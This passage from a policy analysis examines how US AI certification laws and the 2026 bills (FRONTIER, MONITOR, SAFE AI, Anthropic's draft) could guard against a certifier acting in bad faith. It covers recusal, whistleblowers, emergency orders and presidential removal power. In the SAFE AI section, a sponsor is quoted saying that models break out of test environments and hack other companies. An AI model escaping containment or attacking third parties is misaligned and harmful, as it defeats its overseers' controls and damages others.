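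The equal-treatment rule does less to prevent wrongful approval. A certifier could comply by approving everyone, and if it gave a friend an undeserved certificate, the friend's rivals could argue that they should get one too.

### Recusal, contact logs and whistleblowers

A recusal rule takes an official off a case in which they have a financial interest or a personal quarrel. It would have stopped Emil Michael from writing the risk assessment of a company he was negotiating with. However, it can't take the president off a case, and the colleague who replaces a recused official may have the same boss and instructions.

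Requiring officials to log calls and meetings makes secret pressure riskier. The two sides still disagree about who called whom on June 12 and what they said, and a log would have settled part of that dispute. Officials can leave a call out, so the statute should make an unlogged contact a ground for reversing the decision.

Federal law bans private lobbying of the decision-makers in formal hearings, and a federal appeals court held in 1993 that the ban covers the president and his staff. The case arose after a committee of senior officials voted in 1992 to exempt some timber sales in Oregon from the law protecting the northern spotted owl. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately pressed members of the committee. Congress could extend the ban to AI certification by requiring formal hearings, though these are slow. The government might also argue that the Supreme Court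 has since strengthened the president's right to direct his subordinates.

Whistleblower protection is one of the few rules that work as well against wrongful approval as against wrongful refusal. A tester who knows that a superior has hidden a bad result may be the only person able to expose it. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees, who take their complaints to the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board. In early 2025 President Trump fired the special counsel and a Democratic member of the board. A certification statute could let whistleblowers go directly to court and name people cleared to hear secret evidence. It should also cover staff at developers and private auditors, who often see the results first.

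### Emergency orders that expire

Lutnick's June letter had no end date. When an order has one, officials have to act to keep it in force, and an official who has lost interest in the quarrel or run out of evidence may let it lapse.

How much an expiry date limits abuse depends on how easy renewal is. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a notice. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Drug control law is stricter. The attorney general can ban a new substance temporarily for two years and extend the ban by one more, but keeping it banned after that requires a full proceeding.

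Two years is far too long to hold an AI model. The statute could limit emergency holds to seven days, with one extension of perhaps three weeks if a judge or a backup certifier found that the evidence supported it. Each order would have to list what the developer must do to end the hold, which would stop officials from holding out for an "attitude fix".

An expiry date doesn't help when the danger is real and the certifier favors the developer, because the certifier can let the order lapse. The certifier should therefore have to publish its reasons for ending an order as well as for renewing it. If the developer plans to publish a model's weights, the order could stay in force until a backup certifier has reviewed the evidence.

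### The CAISI director who lasted days

All these rules depend on officials who can follow them without losing their jobs. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, was out of the job within days.

News reports disagree about why. In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department says it selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his departure to his ties to the company and says he lasted four days. The Associated Press says only that the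 department hired and then fired him.

Officials may have been honestly worried that Burns would be testing models from Anthropic, his former employer. Recusal is the usual remedy, but it would have been awkward for a director overseeing only a handful of developers. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and the reports do not mention that as an objection. The conflict of interest therefore doesn't fully explain his removal, though he had left Anthropic more recently.

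Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the post still had no permanent holder. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money, but critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings.

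### What remains after Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, Congress protected regulators mainly by giving them fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could, largely ending the protection against dismissal without cause.

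Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how his subordinates use it, so he must be able to remove them. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the text, history and 140 years of practice supported Congress.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It held that a governor accused of misconduct must see an explanation of the evidence and have a chance to respond. But the court based the exception on a tradition going back to the country's first national banks, and an AI certifier has no such tradition.

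A certifier that can block a private company's product almost certainly uses executive power, so the president could fire its leaders at will. A fixed term would make an early dismissal stand out as unusual but would not prevent it. The FBI director has a ten-year term, and Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his.

The law is less clear for lower-level staff. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the court did not settle whether Congress can still protect officials appointed by agency heads, or ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil-service protections. A statute that relied on protecting testers from removal would probably be challenged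 in court.

The justices also left open whether Congress can shield offices that have no executive power from the president's control. Congress might therefore be able to protect a body that tests models and publishes the results but cannot block anything. Congress already has the GAO, whose head serves a fifteen-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. A testing office there could contradict a dishonest certifier, as the GAO did over Plan B. But it would need developers to cooperate or another agency to enforce its access to models.

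Separate funding has similar limits. Congress or the White House could cut CAISI's small budget in any year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next payment. Automatic payments would prevent that, but a hostile director could still leave the money unspent.

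Procedural rules seem safest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party. The president could get around the supermajority rule by firing the minority members and either appointing more agreeable ones or leaving their seats empty. Requiring Senate confirmation would slow him down, but only if the law also barred acting officials from voting.

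A quorum rule could even help a hostile president. When Trump removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and could not decide cases for most of that year. If an AI certifier lost its quorum under a law that makes models wait for certification, no new model could be released. The statute should send applications to the backup certifier as soon as the quorum is lost, not at the deadline.

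## How well do the US laws and bills of 2026 guard against a bad-faith certifier?

None of the 2026 proposals would reliably stop both wrongful refusal and wrongful approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make it hard to let a dangerous model through and easy to hold up a safe one. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would do the reverse. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would leave the power to block a model with the Commerce Department, whose secretary took Anthropic's models offline in June.

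The proposals are all at an early stage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the oldest, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as pending in committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills and may change them.

### The three bills and their sponsors' reasons

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later "substantial modification". Licensed private verifiers (IVOs) would check developers. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one its developer uses only internally. The bill would also have stopped states from passing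 new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers.

The sponsors wanted one set of national rules that spares small companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill covers only developers that invest heavily in AI research. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, preferred uniform standards to fifty sets of state rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, said in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but competing verifiers can.

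Safety groups objected to the override of state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had already objected to it in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it was worse than no law because it overrode state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* added that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

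Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, sets no binding federal safety standards, and does not have Obernolte's name on it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the testing. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake. Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

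Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Under the draft, the government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

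*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs said companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy wanted clear rules and an outside check, with room for Utah and other states to add safeguards. The announcement promises "due process" but does not describe the procedure.

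### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI bill on October 16. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes its main provisions. Outside evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risk, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

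Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics by saying that the company had drafted its policy ideas as legislation because congressional offices wanted to see how they would look. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement at length.

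### The four proposals compared

The entries for the first three bills are based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues and the sponsors' announcements. "Not reported" means that neither gives details on that point.

| Question | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model? | Commerce | Commerce, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
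| On what standard? | No binding federal standard | Not reported | Government standards, plus a judgement that the model is too dangerous | Catastrophic risk, with a threshold from California law |
| Who tests? | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators that certify themselves |
| What if the certifier does nothing? | Model apparently goes ahead | Model waits, unless the text sets a default | Not reported | Model goes ahead |
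| Which court reviews, and how fast? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | A federal court, before any block |
| How long do emergency orders last? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The judge would decide |
| Can the president dismiss the decider? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not the judge |
| Does stronger state law survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |

If the bills have no rules on delay and review, general law applies. A developer could ask a district court to set aside an arbitrary decision or to order a decision that Commerce had unreasonably delayed. The D.C. Circuit said in 2004 that a reasonable time is normally weeks or months, so Commerce could leave an application undecided for three months without clearly breaking the law. If the statute set no end date for an emergency order, the order would last until Commerce lifted it or a judge stopped it.

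Each bill would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss its head as freely as the Commerce Secretary, whatever the bill said about dismissal.

### A safe model from a critic

Suppose a developer has publicly attacked the president and now wants to release a model that any honest tester would pass.

Under MONITOR, a hostile official could leave the application unanswered or keep asking questions. The developer would be better placed than Anthropic was in June, because it would have an application on file and a signed report in which an IVO judged the model safe. A judge could compare that report with the official's reasons, unless Congress exempted the scheme from ordinary judicial review, as it did with export control. But the model would stay off the market in the meantime. An official could also target the IVO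 if Commerce controls its licence.

SAFE would give critics a published standard, which no one had in June, but the standard would arrive late. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the bill would take 18 months to start. They object that this is far too slow to deal with the risks. The delay is also a problem for developers, because the government could halt a model before writing the standards meant to limit that power. If models keep their lead for six months, three generations could pass during the delay. The sponsors say the emergency power is for a "serious and immediate danger", and Congress could add a short expiry date that applied from the first day.

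A hostile official could quietly misuse the bill's most original power, which lets CAISI require a company to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on inputs to their development. An honest CAISI could use this to stop a dangerous race towards AI that improves itself, but a dishonest one could demand tighter limits from a critic than from its rivals, and the only visible damage would be a weaker model a year later. Limits that applied equally to every developer above a certain size would be much harder to abuse. Testing before internal use could be abused in a similar way, since a company would have to wait for the government before its own staff could use a new model.

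Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a developer apparently wouldn't need approval in advance, so Commerce couldn't harm it by staying silent. Commerce would have to issue an order, which the developer could contest. However, the developer would have no binding standard on which to base its challenge. The July text weighed benefits against catastrophic risk, but that test was too loose to help much.

Anthropic's draft protects the critic best, because an official acting out of spite would have to make a detailed case to a judge whom the president cannot fire and who need not defer to the official's view.

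However, Cimino said the draft "doesn't replace" the government's export controls or its other national security powers. Lutnick used export controls in June, and he could send the same letter again the day after Anthropic's bill became law. Hashim and colleagues don't report any limit on those powers in the other three bills. A hostile official would have little reason to use a certification statute that requires tests, stated reasons and review by judges if a one-page letter had the same effect. A certification law therefore needs a clause that makes its own procedure the only way to restrict an AI model's release on safety grounds, apart from a short emergency hold.

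### A dangerous model from a friend

Suppose a company whose chief executive is close to the administration has a model that gives novices real help in making a pathogen.

MONITOR's protection against a bad-faith certifier is strongest at the start, because a Commerce official has to sign an approval and an IVO has to test the model. Both checks could still fail together if the developer picks a lenient IVO and the official doesn't object. The public would then depend on someone with both the evidence and the right to sue.

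Under SAFE, government evaluators inside the company would probably learn of a danger before anyone else. But they would work for the same administration as the Secretary, who could decide not to act on their findings. CAISI's staff have already seen their new director removed within days and their reports go unpublished. The evaluators could become the best witnesses against a corrupt approval if the final text let them take their findings to Congress or a court and protected them for doing so.

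SAFE's liability rule is the strongest safeguard in any of the bills against a wrongful approval, because it does not need the certifier's cooperation. Anyone the model harmed could sue the developer whatever Commerce decided, unless the final text lets the developer use the government's approval as a defence. The threat of lawsuits would make even a well-connected company more careful. Like insurance, though, liability only weakly deters a disaster that would cost more than the company has.

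The revised FRONTIER Act would do little to stop the friend. It sets no binding standard, so the friend could hire an accommodating verifier, and Commerce could help by doing nothing. The July version did have one useful check. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it required a yearly review of the auditors' independence by the GAO, whose head the president can't dismiss. That review would come too late to stop a single bad release, but it could identify a verifier that never failed anyone.

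Anthropic's draft offers the weakest protection. The evaluator would need no licence, and Commerce could protect a friend by never filing a petition. States could not impose their own suspensions. Cimino points out that the draft leaves companies liable under state common law, so victims could still sue afterwards.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is another gap. Cimino said it comes directly from California law, which counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that helped attackers shut down one hospital and kill twenty patients would apparently fall below that threshold.

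### Two designs that mirror each other

The earlier worked example, in which each approver is wrong 24 percent of the time, shows how differently MONITOR and Anthropic's draft distribute the risk. If MONITOR requires a favourable IVO report as well as Commerce's approval, a model can be released only when both approve. Under Anthropic's draft, a model is blocked only when both Commerce and a judge want to block it, so approval from either is enough for release.

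| Design | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR, with an IVO independent of Commerce | 42.2% | 5.8% |
| MONITOR, with an IVO that Commerce controls | 27.8% | 20.2% |
| Revised FRONTIER or SAFE, if Commerce alone decides | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Anthropic's draft | 5.8% | 42.2% |

The figures are invented and leave a good deal out, including the liability rule in SAFE and the difference between a refusal and a long delay. They also assume that officials use only the bill's own procedure. If Commerce can send an export-control letter instead of going to court, wrongful refusal under Anthropic's draft rises back towards 24 percent, while wrongful approval stays at 42.2 percent. The draft then protects the critic much less than it seems to, and the public is still exposed to the harm from wrongful approvals.

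### The backlash against Anthropic's draft

*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caring about safety, "on the defensive". Critics mainly objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

Some of the anger was about evaluators. Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Indian pollution auditors, chosen and paid by the plants, behaved much as he predicts. The draft would also never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an auditing institute, told Hashim that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can change over time. The coalition of safety groups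 that wrote to the Senate in September had also asked for binding government standards.

These objections seem right about a friend's dangerous model. But in the other test, an official could write a government standard that only the critic fails, so the groups' demand is safest if the agency must publish its final criteria in advance.

The court-first rule is harder to judge. The draft told the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since the petition has to show why the model is dangerous. But because the draft mentions only the harm of blocking, a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress meant the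 other harm to count for less. Congress could fix this by adding one clause that tells the court to consider both.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to the order of events. He argued that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He thought a formal power to do this, open to a quick court challenge, would be much better than the improvised one officials used against Fable 5.

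Cimino compared the draft with the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order, lasting at most five days, without first notifying the employer. If Anthropic's draft had a similar provision, Commerce could stop a model within hours with a judge's approval, and would have to defend the order with the developer present within five days. That would answer much of Mowshowitz's objection while still preventing an angry official from stopping a model without a judge's approval, though it assumes that a judge is always available at short notice.

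Commerce also needs evidence for its petition. Cimino said an independent evaluator's assessment would back the department's case, but Hashim reports that the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. Either way, as Mowshowitz points out, the evaluator the developer hires may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A court-first rule would be much stronger if government testers, as in SAFE, could give the judge evidence the developer had not paid for.

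Hashim read Anthropic's draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. He quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic had good grounds for its fear after the events of February and June, and Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abusive threats seriously. But Anthropic would profit from a weak blocking power, so its draft is poor evidence of how much protection a developer needs.

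Cimino conceded some points, saying Anthropic would rewrite the provision overriding state law and make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported the promised revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino offered only to continue discussing the government's power to block models, though he agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government never uses that power.

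### State laws as a second check

California, New York and, later, Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

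None of the three states issues a certificate that a developer must have before release, so a hostile state official cannot block a critic by refusing one. For the same reason, states cannot overrule a federal refusal. State laws are most useful in the second test. If a well-connected developer ignored its own safety framework and Commerce ignored the violation, California's attorney general could sue without federal approval. A whistleblower at the company would also have a place to report it, which the July FRONTIER Act did not provide.

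A state lawsuit is still a limited remedy. A $1 million fine is trivial to a company that earns billions, and a developer could write itself an easy framework, follow it, and legally release a dangerous model. The value of SB 53 therefore depends on how strictly California applies it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

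State officials can also act in bad faith. New York placed its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that Maria Vullo ran at the time of the NRA dispute. A state attorney general running for governor might want to sue a company friendly to the president whether or not its model was dangerous. This would do less damage than a federal official could, because the state would have to prove its case in court and could not take the model off the market by sending a letter.

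For most of 2026 the main proposals in Congress would have removed this check. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law, and so would a September Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft followed in October. By December all three bills had dropped the override of stronger state laws. Cimino warned that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain the states, so the override could easily return in exchange for their votes.
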